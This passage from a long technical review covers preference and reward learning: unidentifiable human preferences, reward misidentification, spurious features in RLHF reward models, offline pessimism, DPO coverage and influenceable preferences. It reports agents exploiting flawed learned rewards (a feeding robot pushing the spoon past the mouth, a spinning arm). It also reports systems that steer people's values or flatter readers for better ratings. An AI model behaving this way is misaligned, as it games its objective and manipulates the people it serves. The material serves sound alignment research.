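Observing her in more environments does not help, because π already contains what she would do in every situation. The swapped drinks machine ruled out that the man just wanted the left button, but not that he wants coffee and tends to pick the worse option. With a β of −1, such a man would also press the left button 73.1% of the time on the first machine and the right button 73.1% of the time on the second.

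An agent that infers a reward from observed behaviour could perform very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show that, whatever policy the agent follows, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward that fits the behaviour.

### Does simplicity help?

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work for inferring what people want from what they do. They consider pairs made up of a reward function, which represents what a person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

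Any program that produces a planner and a reward that fit Ana's behaviour, including the true pair, can also produce her policy by applying the planner to the reward. A few more lines turn that policy into the explanation "she wants nothing and acts out of habit" or "she wants to do exactly what she does". These useless explanations are therefore never much more complex than the simplest pair that fits. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes only a few lines, so the explanation that Ana wants tiny jumpers is about as simple as the true one.

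They also argue that the true pair is probably much more complex than the useless ones, because it has to record which of a person's actions are mistakes. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's biases would need thousands of such details, and people often disagree about what counts as a bias. This part of the argument is a conjecture supported by examples.

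Critics of the conjecture argue that if human behaviour comes from something like wants and planning, the true pair may be complicated and still be the shortest way to produce that behaviour. The useless pairs would then be slightly longer, since they have to produce the policy first. The critics add that a similar argument would apply to physics. One could always replace the laws of nature with a single law that lists everything that happens, yet few people think this makes simplicity useless to physicists.

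This is a good objection to the conjecture, but it helps less when a robot has to act. A physicist who wants only to predict events can use any theory that predicts them. The robot needs to know which part of its model is the goal, and the model with tiny jumpers predicts Ana's behaviour just as well. Whether that model is a few symbols longer or shorter depends on details such as the programming language, and it seems unwise to base the robot's treatment of her clothes on those details.

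### What modest assumptions can do

People constantly judge one another's wants and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* because they concern what counts as a want or a mistake. They hope, but do not prove, that a few of these assumptions and enough data would let a learner infer the rest.

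Even the very weak assumption that people get what they want more often than chance would predict rules out some explanations of their behaviour. If it holds, the man at the drinks machine can't be a coffee lover with a β of −1, and Ana can't be trying to shrink her jumpers. But the assumption only helps identify the direction of a preference, not how much of someone's behaviour comes from bias, and it will be false for some people in some situations.

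Examining how people reach their decisions might reveal more about what they want than their actions alone. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand and can lose only if her opponent Bob has the two remaining tens. She calls (matches his bet). She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and think, based on his confidence, that he does have them. The two rewards are exact opposites and lead to the same action, but through different calculations. Someone who could read those calculations could tell which reward Alice was pursuing, but only by making another assumption about how to interpret her, that the quantity labelled "chance of winning" in her head really is that.

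Attempts to learn the planner from data have had mixed results. One method that Armstrong and Mindermann call promising starts by assuming noisy rationality, then adjusts the planner to fit a person's systematic errors. Skalse and Abate's review reports that learning the planner and the reward in separate steps ran into significant practical difficulties. They also cite experiments in which a wrong model of the person led to large errors in the inferred reward, which shrank when the model was more accurate. So assumptions about the person may be useful even if they are imperfect.

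Some disagreements about what a person wants will remain even with an excellent model of that person. Suppose the man at the drinks machine has told his friends that he is giving up coffee, but still presses the coffee button most afternoons. He may want the coffee and have told his friends otherwise for show, or he may want to quit and keep lapsing. Both explanations predict the same behavior, but a robot that brings him drinks has to act on one of them.

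## Why can a reward that predicts people's choices lead to bad behaviour?

Developers often show people two recordings of a robot, or two answers from a language model, and ask which is better, rather than inferring what people want from their actions. Comparing takes less skill than demonstrating the task, so a patient who could never operate a robot arm can still say which of two attempts at feeding went better. People's choices form another kind of record, and a system can learn a reward from it without acting or asking anything further.

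The standard method uses the *Bradley-Terry model*. It adds up the reward r(s,a) over a whole recording to get a total, r(A) for recording A and r(B) for recording B, and assumes that people choose B with probability

P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

This is the noisy-rationality formula from the drinks machine example, with β set to 1 and people choosing between recordings instead of buttons. Under this formula, if B's total is three points higher, people choose B 95.3% of the time. Training adjusts the reward function to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Developers then test the reward function on comparisons they left out of training.

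A reward function can predict people's choices and still produce very bad behaviour when an agent tries to maximise it. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) calls this *reward misidentification* and studies it in simulated robots.

### Three robots with the wrong reward

The robots had to reach for a target, feed a patient with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a patient's arm. Tien and colleagues knew the true reward for each task but hid it from the learner. They took a policy that did the task well, replaced anything from none to all of its actions with random ones, and recorded 324 attempts of varying quality. They used the true reward to label the better attempt in each of the 52,326 possible pairs. They then fitted a reward function to these labels, trained a new policy on it, and compared that policy with one trained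 on the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 0.966 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Scratching | 0.928 | 0.01 | 0.97 |

The test comparisons came from 60 attempts that were not in the training data, so memorisation doesn't explain the high accuracy.

For the feeding robot, let x be how far the spoon is in front of the patient's mouth, so that x is negative when the spoon is behind it. The true reward penalises the distance, |x|. In most recordings the spoon approached from the front, where x and |x| are equal, and the learned reward penalised x instead. When the spoon is behind the mouth, x keeps falling as the spoon moves further away, so the learned reward rises while the true reward falls. The robot learned to bring the spoon towards the patient's face and on past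 it. Its average true reward was −27, compared with 129 for the policy trained on the true reward.

The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. In the recordings, faster arm movement went with slightly higher reward, and spinning let the robot reach speeds not found in the recordings. The learned reward correctly scored a folded arm below a successful reach, but it scored a folded, spinning arm above both.

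Tien and colleagues ruled out poor training as the cause of the bad behaviour by using the learned reward to score both the new, badly behaved policy and a good one. The bad policy scored higher in feeding (277 to 124), reaching (45 to 3) and scratching (17 to 10). If training had failed to maximise the learned reward, the bad policy would have scored below the good one, which the same robot could carry out, and better training could only have raised the bad policy's score further.

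By contrast, in a simulated running task, the reward learned from the largest set of comparisons correctly ranked the good policy above the policy trained on that reward, scoring them 816 and 191. The fault was therefore in the policy training. The true reward for this task is unusually simple, since it depends almost entirely on forward speed.

### Testing in the wrong places

Suppose the spoon ends up behind the head in 2% of recordings, and only its final position matters. A reward of −x ranks every pair correctly when both spoons end up in front, which is about 96% of pairs. Held-out comparisons include such recordings at the same rate, so the reward will score at least 96% on them too. But a policy that maximises −x puts the spoon behind the head every time, rather than 2% of the time.

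Adding more comparisons of the same kind does little to fix this. When Tien and colleagues increased the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326, the scratching reward's test accuracy rose from 0.869 to 0.928, but the robot's success rate rose only from 0% to 1.3%.

They also measured the distance between the learned rewards and the true one, which depends on the states used in the calculation. On the recorded states, a larger neural network came closer to the true reward than a smaller one (0.210 against 0.233), but on the states that policies reached during training, it was further away (0.707 against 0.598). Labelling errors had a similar effect. Rewards learned from a simulated labeller who got about 3% of pairs wrong had test accuracy at least as high as those learned from a perfect labeller, but they produced far worse policies. Someone who picks the reward function with the best test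 score may therefore pick the more harmful one. A fair test would need comparisons from the states the new policy will reach, which aren't available until it acts.

The reward function also needs the information people used to judge. In a version of the feeding task where the learned reward worked well, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. When the researchers removed information about the food from the reward function's input, success fell to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth without keeping the food on it. A policy trained on the true reward also had no information about the food, yet it succeeded 99% of the time, so the policy did not need that information.

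Chance also affects whether a learned reward depends on the wrong feature. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) describes an agent that walks to a goal square carrying a glass of water. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent goes straight to the goal and stays there, still water is a good sign that it has arrived. But an agent rewarded for still water can earn that reward by stopping anywhere. Chen and colleagues ran each experiment five times with different random starting values, and good and bad methods differed mainly in how many of the five runs settled on the wrong feature.

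Tien and colleagues tried to fix this by penalising the policy for reaching states unlike the recorded ones, using a separate network to estimate how unusual each state was. The policy learned to exploit that network too, and performance got worse. Fifty rounds of new comparisons on the policy's own behaviour did not solve the problem either.

### The same problem in language models

Developers train many AI assistants by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which a reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers and then scores the assistant's new answers. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) analyse these comparisons as a problem in causal inference. They treat the texts like medical treatments and the choice between them as the outcome, and ask what someone would have chosen if the texts had been different. As with the doctors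 and the drug, records can answer this question under certain conditions, but Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that two of these conditions often fail.

One is *overlap*, which requires every combination of relevant features to occur in the data. Good answers tend to be truthful and also to follow instructions, so it is hard to tell how much each quality counts. Only pairs in which one answer is more truthful and the other follows instructions better are informative about this. If the differences between answers are normally distributed with correlation ρ, the share of such pairs is

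1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π

This is 50% when ρ is 0, about 30% when it is 0.6, and about 14% when it is 0.9.

To test the effect, the researchers invented a labeller who gives truthfulness a weight of 1/4 and instruction-following a weight of 3/4. They trained reward models on sets of pairs that differed in ρ, the correlation between the two qualities. As ρ rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs of the same kind fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. On pairs where the two qualities conflicted, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%, not far above guessing. The popular dataset they used, UltraFeedback, has a correlation of 0.63 overall.

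The other condition is that there are no hidden confounders, such as a labeller's expertise. Medical experts ask specialised questions, get answers full of jargon, and like them. If the record doesn't show who was an expert, a reward model may learn that jargon is the right way to answer any medical question.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated this with two groups of labellers. One group wrote ordinary requests and judged how helpful the answers were. The other wrote prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour and judged how harmless the answers were. A reward model that was given each labeller's aim predicted 64.1% of choices on these usual combinations of aim and prompt, but only 54.9% on unusual ones, such as a labeller judging helpfulness on a prompt meant to provoke bad behaviour.

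They tried two changes to the reward model. The first gave it a separate output for each aim. When a fifth of the training pairs were unusual combinations, this raised accuracy on such combinations from 56.7% to 58.6%. The second added another network, trained to predict the labeller's aim from the reward model's internal features, and penalised the reward model when the prediction was right. (Wen and colleagues used the same method to remove information about a clone's previous action from its internal features.) With both changes, accuracy reached 61.3%. When the training data contained no unusual combinations, neither change helped. The experiment was also easier than real life, because records of people's choices seldom state what the people were trying to judge.

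### Separating causes from their companions

Even the best possible predictor can make the same mistake. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates people who care only about an answer's content, in a setting where a hidden factor makes good answers longer. The reward model is given the exact length but only a noisy measure of content. Length therefore helps predict quality, so an accurate predictor should use it, and an assistant can then raise its score by padding its answers.

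Several recent methods try to keep such features out of the reward. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, split a language model's internal features into two groups and let the reward depend only on the first. They limit how much information the first group can hold and train the second so that another network cannot predict people's preferences from it.

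It is unclear why this should remove misleading features. A polite opening that usually accompanies good answers predicts preferences just as a real cause does, so training would tend to put it in the first group. The limit on information may favour features that predict more broadly. The method did help in tests. Yang and colleagues added the words "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in training, then to 30% of both in testing. Compared with training on clean data, a standard reward model lost 11.4 percentage points of accuracy on familiar kinds of prompt and 5.8 on new datasets, while theirs lost 1.7 and 1.1.

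Their results on unfamiliar mathematics problems also show that reward misidentification is not confined to simulated robots:

| Reward model | Accuracy on pairs of answers | Problems solved after training on it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.0% | 83.1% |
| InfoRM, an earlier method | 82.5% | 49.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | 85.6% | 89.6% |

Before this training, the language model solved 80.0% of the problems. InfoRM's test accuracy on pairs was only half a point below the standard model's, which gave no sign that the assistant trained on it would end up far worse than when it started. During training, the predicted reward and the assistant's real performance increasingly diverged. InfoRM was a competing method in this comparison, and its own developers might have got better results from it.

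*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which a learner can provably recover the features that should count. One is that someone can name and measure a stand-in for the misleading feature, such as an answer's length, so the learner can keep only what is independent of it. Another is that there are many labellers who all care about the right features, and no irrelevant feature influences all of them. If every labeller is swayed by a confident tone, no analysis of their choices will show that tone shouldn't matter.

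Ng and colleagues tested only the first approach on text. In one test, the phrase "Yes, you are right" accompanied correct answers during training, and they varied how often it did so afterwards. In the worst case, their reward model was 63% accurate and an ordinary one was 47% accurate. In another test, where positive shoe reviews had mentioned colour and negative ones had mentioned size, the corresponding figures were 60% and 31%. Random guessing got 49%. The method also discards any good quality that goes with the stand-in. For example, if careful answers are usually longer, removing everything related to length also removes some information about how careful an answer is.

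Another approach, causal rubrics, changes the data. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) starts from a list of qualities that ought to matter. A language model rewrites answers to alter one quality at a time, which supplies some of the missing combinations. The method also attaches pairs of answers to unrelated questions and labels them as ties. If the reward model has learned to favour bullet points, training on these ties teaches it to give bullet points no credit when the content is irrelevant. The method depends on the list being right and on the language model changing only the intended quality.

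### Preferences with reasons

The person who made a choice may be able to say which feature mattered. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of teaching a robot to pick up a box big enough for toys. In every comparison the big box is red and the small one is blue, so "choose red" and "choose big" fit the person's choices equally well. Adding the reason "because the box is larger" would distinguish between the two rules.

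Their method uses a language model to turn the reason into a direction ψ in the space of features that describe a recording. It then splits the recording's features φ into a part along that direction and a remainder:

φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ,  φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

Training requires the first part of the reward to explain the preference. The stricter version of the method also trains the rest of the reward to be equal for both recordings, so colour can't determine the choice unless the reason mentions it.

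Hwang and colleagues trained reward functions for simulated robots that had to handle the larger of two cubes, then swapped the colours. On the task of picking up a cube, an ordinary reward function trained on that task alone was right in 54% of the swapped comparisons. Training on two tasks together raised this to 60%, and using the reasons raised it to 82%. When the reward functions learned from images instead of exact positions, the figures were 17%, 17% and 71%, so the ordinary reward function was mostly following the colour.

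Accuracy depends heavily on how the method uses the reasons. A simpler method, which just trained the reward function to predict the stated reason as well as the choice, reached only 62% on the first of these tests. The main method doesn't need a reason for every choice, as its accuracy was still 78% with reasons for a quarter of the comparisons.

Training on two tasks probably made the reasons more useful. The larger cube was always red in one task and always blue in the other, so size was the only feature that fitted "the cube is larger" in both. A learner trained only on the first task might have taken those words to refer to the colour red. The advantage was also uneven. When the researchers trained on four tasks, the reasons did not improve accuracy on pulling a cube.

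A program wrote all the reasons in these experiments, and they were always true. People sometimes give a respectable reason for a choice they made on other grounds, or don't know why they made it. A false reason would tie the reward to the wrong feature more strongly than having no reason would. Even so, using people's reasons seems more promising than trying to find the causes from choices alone, because reasons add information that the choices don't contain.

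### A right reward and a wrong policy

Correcting the reward would not prevent goal misgeneralization. The agent among the coloured spheres had correct rewards throughout training, but it still learned to follow another bot instead of seeking the right order. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse that earns a reward for finding cheese, which is nearly always in the top-left corner of its maze. A mouse that just heads for the corner does almost as well as possible, so training may never correct it. In the paper's experiments, ordinary training produced this fault until about 10% of the mazes had the cheese somewhere else. When training instead favoured mazes where the mouse fell furthest short of the best possible score, 1% was enough to prevent it. This works because the reward in those unusual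 mazes is correct and penalises the mistake. The feeding robot's learned reward would have favoured the robot's mistake, because it was wrong in exactly the rare cases where the spoon was behind the head.

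## Does it help to keep the agent close to what it has observed?

An obvious precaution against errors like the feeding robot's is to keep an agent in situations that appear often in the recordings. Offline reinforcement learning has the most developed theory of how to do this.

### Why rare actions look too good

Suppose a hospital has records of one common treatment and twenty rare ones. The common treatment worked in 70% of 400 cases. Doctors have tried each rare one on only four patients, and each really works half the time. The chance that a particular rare treatment worked for all four of its patients is 1/16, but the chance that at least one of the twenty did is 1 − (15/16)²⁰, or about 72%. When that happens, a learner that picks the treatment with the best record will choose one that works half the time and estimate its success rate at 100%.

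Each estimate is right on average, but picking the highest one introduces error, because an option with few cases can easily have the highest estimate by luck.

Longer tasks make this worse. An action's estimated value usually includes the estimated value of the best action afterwards, so one overrated action raises the estimates for all the actions that lead to it. Suppose a task has five steps with ten possible actions at each, all worth nothing, and each estimate is 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. At each step, the best-looking action has an estimated value of +1 in 1,023 cases out of 1,024, so the whole plan seems worth about 5.

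An agent that could act would try the plan, get nothing and lower its estimates. Wu, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that ordinary reinforcement learning automatically corrects overrated values this way. An agent with only a fixed record can't correct them by trying the plan.

### Subtracting a penalty

The usual remedy is *pessimism*, which scores poorly supported actions low so that the agent avoids them. A simple version subtracts one over the square root of the number of cases. Here is how it works when each case gets a score between 0 and 1:

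| Option | Cases | Average score | Penalty | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| B | 4 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| C | 0 | none | unlimited | excluded |

The agent chooses A. B may be better, but if every option's true value lies within its penalty of its average, A is worth at least 0.65. Under the same assumption, the chosen option falls short of any other option by at most twice that other option's penalty. This limit is 0.10 when the other option has 400 cases. When it has four, the limit is 1, which guarantees nothing.

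The size of the penalty is a choice. With a penalty of 1/√n, an option's true value can fall below its penalised score at most about one time in seven. A penalty of 1.5/√n lowers that limit to about one time in ninety, but makes the agent more reluctant to choose anything unusual.

### What the data have to cover

Jiang and Xie (2025) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* how the same idea works for tasks with many steps. They measure *coverage* by dividing how often a policy would take each action in each state by how often that pair appears in the data. C is the largest of these ratios. If a policy would hang up wool in 20% of its steps and this makes up 10% of the steps in the data, the ratio for that action is 2. If the policy would do something that never appears in the data, C is infinite.

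For any candidate policy π, the pessimistic agent's shortfall in total reward is at most about

V/(1 − γ) · √(C_π · log(|F|·|Π|/δ) / n)

Here V is the largest possible total reward, γ is the discount factor, and n is the number of recorded steps. |F| and |Π| are the numbers of candidate value functions and policies, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Under this guarantee, the agent does about as well as the best policy that the data cover, even if they do not cover the best policy overall. The result assumes that the candidate value functions include the true ones.

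Without pessimism, the formula uses the largest C of any candidate policy, because a single badly covered policy can look best by luck. Often no dataset can make that C small. Jiang and Xie describe a tree in which every action leads to a new state. With two actions at each of 20 steps, the tree has over a million routes, and no dataset can bring the largest C below the number of routes. A pessimistic agent needs good data on only one good route.

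The data do not have to contain that route as a whole. Suppose people flip a coin at every step to choose between two buttons, and the state never changes. Only about one 20-step record in a million shows someone pressing the left button every time. But half of all recorded presses are of the left button, so C is only 2 for the policy that always presses it.

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, give a more practical example. They had recordings of a simulated robot moving between random points in an open area. A person compared short clips and preferred those in which the robot moved anticlockwise. From these judgements and the recordings, the robot learned to circle the area continuously, although no recording contained a complete circuit.

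In long tasks the learner cannot look up C, because C depends on dynamics the learner doesn't know. Jiang and Xie describe an alternative that avoids calculating C. The learner keeps every value function that fits the records about equally well, then judges each policy by the lowest value any of them gives it.

### Caution about what people want

The same method could apply to rewards. Ana may hang up her jumpers to protect their size or to keep fluff out of the machine. Suppose the rack is worth 1 either way, while the dryer with the mesh bag is worth −5 if she cares about size and 2 if she cares about fluff. The worst case is 1 for the rack and −5 for the dryer, so a pessimistic robot uses the rack.

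Unfortunately, behaviour doesn't reveal a constant added to every reward. If the reward for size included an extra 10, it would give 11 for the rack and 5 for the dryer. The worst cases would then be 1 for the rack and 2 for the dryer, so the robot would use the dryer and shrink the jumper.

Jiang and Xie discuss a form of pessimism that judges each policy by its worst-case difference from a reference policy. They apply it to uncertain dynamics, but it also solves this problem. If the reference is Ana's usual practice, using the dryer gains 1 if she cares about fluff and loses 6 if she cares about size, whatever constant the rewards include. The robot therefore stays with the rack, because the dryer's worst case is a loss.

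The result depends on which rewards are on the list. Armstrong and Mindermann's explanations of Ana's behaviour include one in which she wants only to perform exactly the actions she performs. If that reward is on the list, every departure from her habits has a bad worst case, and the robot can safely do nothing except copy her. To do anything more useful, it needs a reason to rule that reward out.

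Wu and colleagues use pessimism in IRL for a different purpose, to reduce how much the learner has to practise. Their method alternates between finding a reward that favours the expert's behaviour over the learner's and training the learner on that reward. In one example, an expert always turns left in a branching maze. A candidate reward may also put a point at the end of some other path, and an ordinary learner may have to search the entire maze to find it. Even if the reward is low on all the other paths, the learner has to try them to find that out. A pessimistic learner gives the other paths low values from the start and goes left.

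Their learner still acts between rounds and adds its own attempts to the data, which helps it recover from small mistakes and limits compounding error. Because it isn't a passive observer, its success doesn't show that pessimism can make up for a wrong reward. Tien and colleagues' robots, for example, learned to exploit a penalty for unusual states.

### Language models that leave their data

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains a language model on recorded comparisons between answers, without a separate reward model. It treats β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as the reward for answer y, where π is the model being trained, π_ref is the model before this training, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to π_ref. Training raises this reward for preferred answers relative to rejected ones.

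Reinforcement learning from human feedback instead trains the model on its own new answers, with a penalty for drifting from π_ref. Researchers had often treated the two methods as equivalent in theory, but *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proved that DPO needs much broader coverage.

The proof uses three possible answers. Suppose the original model gives each of the first two half the time and never gives the third, and people like the first two equally. DPO might lower both probabilities from 0.5 to 0.452. The model still fits the comparisons as well as before, because the ratio between the two hasn't changed. But the remaining probability, about 9.5%, has gone to the third answer, which nobody has judged. Training on the model's own answers would reveal this drift, because the penalty for departing from the original model would apply to whatever the model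 now writes.

DPO can therefore fail unless the original model gives every possible answer a reasonable probability. The method with a reward model needs good coverage only of policies fairly close to the original, as long as its reward scores are bounded. Song and colleagues also tested a version of DPO that adds a drift penalty, calculated on the model's own answers without new human judgements. On a summarising task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, this version had a win rate of 50.5%, compared with 44.4% for plain DPO, and drifted less.

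Later work supports the distinction. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) advises against DPO when the comparisons cover the possible answers poorly. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, measured the difference on a model with 8 billion parameters:

| Training | Mathematics problems solved | Win rate on general requests |
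|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| DPO on the original model's answers | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO on the current model's answers | 58.7% | 83.1% |

The model didn't need fresh answers at every step. On mathematics, refreshing them every 100 steps worked just as well.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, explain that fresh answers help because each round brings the model closer to the policy it should learn, which makes comparisons between its new answers more informative. In their mathematical setting, cutting the error from 0.1 to 0.01 can take 100 times as many comparisons if the answers all come from the original model, but only about twice as many with fresh answers and large enough batches.

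This is a good argument against relying on fixed comparisons, but someone or something has to judge the new answers. Lanchantin and colleagues checked mathematical answers automatically and used a reward model for general requests. The reward model tended to score longer answers higher, and the answers grew longer during training. When the researchers trained the model only on general requests, the share of mathematics problems it solved fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on new answers gives the model more practice at earning the reward, which helps only to the extent that the reward reflects how good the answers are.

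The drift penalty is also weaker than it looks. It usually measures *KL divergence*, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the new model's answers. Suppose the new model gives a certain answer one time in ten, while the original gave it one time in 220,000. If the other answers keep their relative frequencies, the divergence is only about 0.9. The summarising models in Song and colleagues' tests drifted by 27 to 69. Jiang and Xie warn that this kind of penalty lets a policy move very far outside the data.

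### When almost any reward will do

Keeping the agent close to good data can also hide a bad reward. Shin and colleagues took 17 standard offline tasks and replaced every reward with either zero or the average reward, neither of which contains any information about what the agent should do. In 12 of the 17 tasks, performance fell by less than their threshold of 20%, and sometimes it rose.

| Task and recordings | True reward | Average everywhere | Zero everywhere | Random actions |
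|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot, expert | 467.8 | 511.1 | 493.1 | −285.8 |
| Hopping robot, medium skill | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 |
| Maze, trips to random places | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 |

These scores come from an algorithm that copies recorded actions, giving more weight to those that turned out well. When the reward is zero everywhere, all actions get equal weight and the algorithm becomes behaviour cloning, so an agent trained on recordings of an expert running also runs.

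In the maze, the recorded trips went to many different places, so the agent needed the reward to determine where to go. Shin and colleagues found that rewards matter most when the recordings are random or come from several tasks.

To find out whether a system has learned the right values, one should therefore test it on recordings like those. A robot that has watched only Ana might do the laundry perfectly even if it assigned a reward of zero to everything. Its good behaviour would be useful, but it would be almost no evidence that the robot knows what she wants.

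### What the penalty misses

Pessimism protects against having too few cases, but it doesn't correct for a hidden common cause. In the earlier example of the doctors and the drug, 74% of treated patients in the records survived, but only 25% would survive if everyone took the drug. Suppose the records leave out blood pressure. With four treated patients, the drug's penalised score is 0.74 − 0.50 = 0.24, just below the true survival rate of 0.25. With 400 it is 0.69, and with 40,000 it is 0.735. More records of the same kind shrink the penalty but don't remove the bias, so the agent becomes more confident in a policy under which three quarters of patients would die.

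A safe penalty would need a part that doesn't shrink, and its size would have to be based on knowledge of what the records omit. Jiang and Xie note that hidden confounders cause significant difficulties and call for methods from causal inference.

Pessimism can also fail when a familiar action has a rare but disastrous outcome. It works well if Ana never puts wool in the dryer, because the robot avoids an action it has never seen. But suppose option A is a washing cycle that floods the kitchen once in 10,000 washes. There is a 96% chance that 400 recorded washes include no flood. If a flood scores −1,000, the cycle's true average is about 0.60 rather than 0.70, so the pessimistic score of 0.65 is too high.

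The penalty failed because it was calculated for scores between 0 and 1. Allowing for scores as low as −1,000 would make it about a thousand times larger, or about 50 points for 400 washes. The robot would then have no good evidence that any cycle was safe. Careful people add to the problem by preventing most disasters before a camera can record them, so someone has to tell the robot which routine actions can go badly wrong and roughly how often.

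The penalty also depends on which situations the learner treats as similar. For a linear model with one feature x, the standard penalty is nearly proportional to |x|/√(Σxᵢ²), where the xᵢ are the recorded values. If x is the spoon's distance in front of the mouth, the penalty is the same five centimetres behind the mouth as five centimetres in front, even if every recording shows the spoon in front. A feeding robot that used this penalty would be as confident behind the mouth, where its reward was wrong, as in front of it. Steier (2025) warns in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that applying guarantees for linear models to the features of an arbitrary neural network can give misleading confidence.

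Even when the penalty works as intended, it can stop an agent from finding something better than what people already do. A pessimistic agent can combine recorded actions in new ways, as the circling robot did, but it avoids actions that the records don't support. Just 13 more cases with the same average would raise option B's score above A's 0.65, but an agent that always chooses A will never collect them.

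Agents that can gather data often add the penalty as a bonus instead of subtracting it, which gives A a score of 0.75 and B 1.40. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) uses this kind of optimism to encourage a language model to write unfamiliar answers during training. A bad answer there does little harm because nobody has to act on it. Trying B on 13 patients could harm them, and we can't tell from the existing records whether it would.

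## What if the agent changes people's values, or faces choices they never made?

Pessimism guards against actions with too little data behind them, but it treats what people want as fixed while the agent works. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research in which preferences shift with age, hunger, the passage of time and people's own past choices. For example, after people choose between two things, they often like the chosen one more and the other one less than they did before. An agent that cooks someone's meals or selects what they read will probably affect what they want next, whether or not anyone intends it.

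### A reward that the agent can alter

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the usual model of an agent to allow for this. They add a variable θ for the person's *cognitive state*, which covers anything that affects how the person judges events, including tastes, beliefs and moods. The reward becomes R_θ(s,a,s′), so the same event can score differently after a change of mind. The dynamics become

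T(s′,θ′|s,θ,a)

which means that an action can change the person as well as the world.

Suppose Ana's robot starts cooking. She likes varied dinners, which are hard to get right, and rates the robot's attempts 6 out of 10 on average. She rates instant noodles 2. But if she eats noodles five nights in a row she grows fond of them, and from then on she rates noodles 9 and varied dinners 4. When the robot doesn't cook, she makes herself a sandwich, which she rates 5 with either taste. Here are the totals for thirty nights:

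| Thirty nights of | Judged by her taste each night | Judged by her original taste | Judged by her acquired taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied dinners | 180 | 180 | 120 |
| Noodles | 235 | 60 | 270 |
| Sandwiches | 150 | 150 | 150 |

A robot that maximises the sum of her nightly ratings will serve noodles. The first five nights earn 10 points and the other 25 earn 225, for a total of 235, compared with 180 for cooking what she already liked. The robot could learn this plan from records alone if they included people who had grown fond of noodles. With enough such records, pessimism wouldn't prevent it.

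More data about Ana wouldn't settle what the robot should do, because the table already contains everything about her tastes. Carroll and colleagues call such a case *normatively ambiguous*, meaning that no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

The fact that the robot produced Ana's new taste may not be enough reason to discount it. Suppose the robot chooses music instead of food, and plays Ana opera. She is bored for five evenings and then loves it. The numbers are the same as in the noodle example, yet most people would call this an education. Carroll and colleagues make the same point by changing the story behind one of their own examples, and conclude that the mathematics alone may not determine which influence is acceptable. *Moral Change or Noise* (2025), a paper on people whose moral judgements shift over time, separates legitimate changes from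 illegitimate ones and argues that alignment requires understanding how a change came about.

### Whose judgement should count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an agent could have when people's rewards change. All eight have flaws, even though the comparison assumes that the agent knows every reward function and how each one changes.

The sum of nightly ratings is the first, and Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning implicitly use it. In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He doesn't want the first exposure, so it scores -100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later exposure at +100. From the third exposure onwards, the system's total is higher than if it hadn't converted him. They also prove, for a simple class of models, that an agent that plans far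 enough ahead will always bring about a permanent change if people's average rating can be higher after the change than without it.

Judging everything by the person's final taste makes steering even more attractive. The five nights of noodles that Ana disliked now count as 9 each, so steering scores higher after five nights instead of twelve. Carroll and colleagues think that the usual way of training language models on human feedback resembles this objective, because people judge an answer after reading it. A model can then get better ratings by flattering its readers or hiding information from them.

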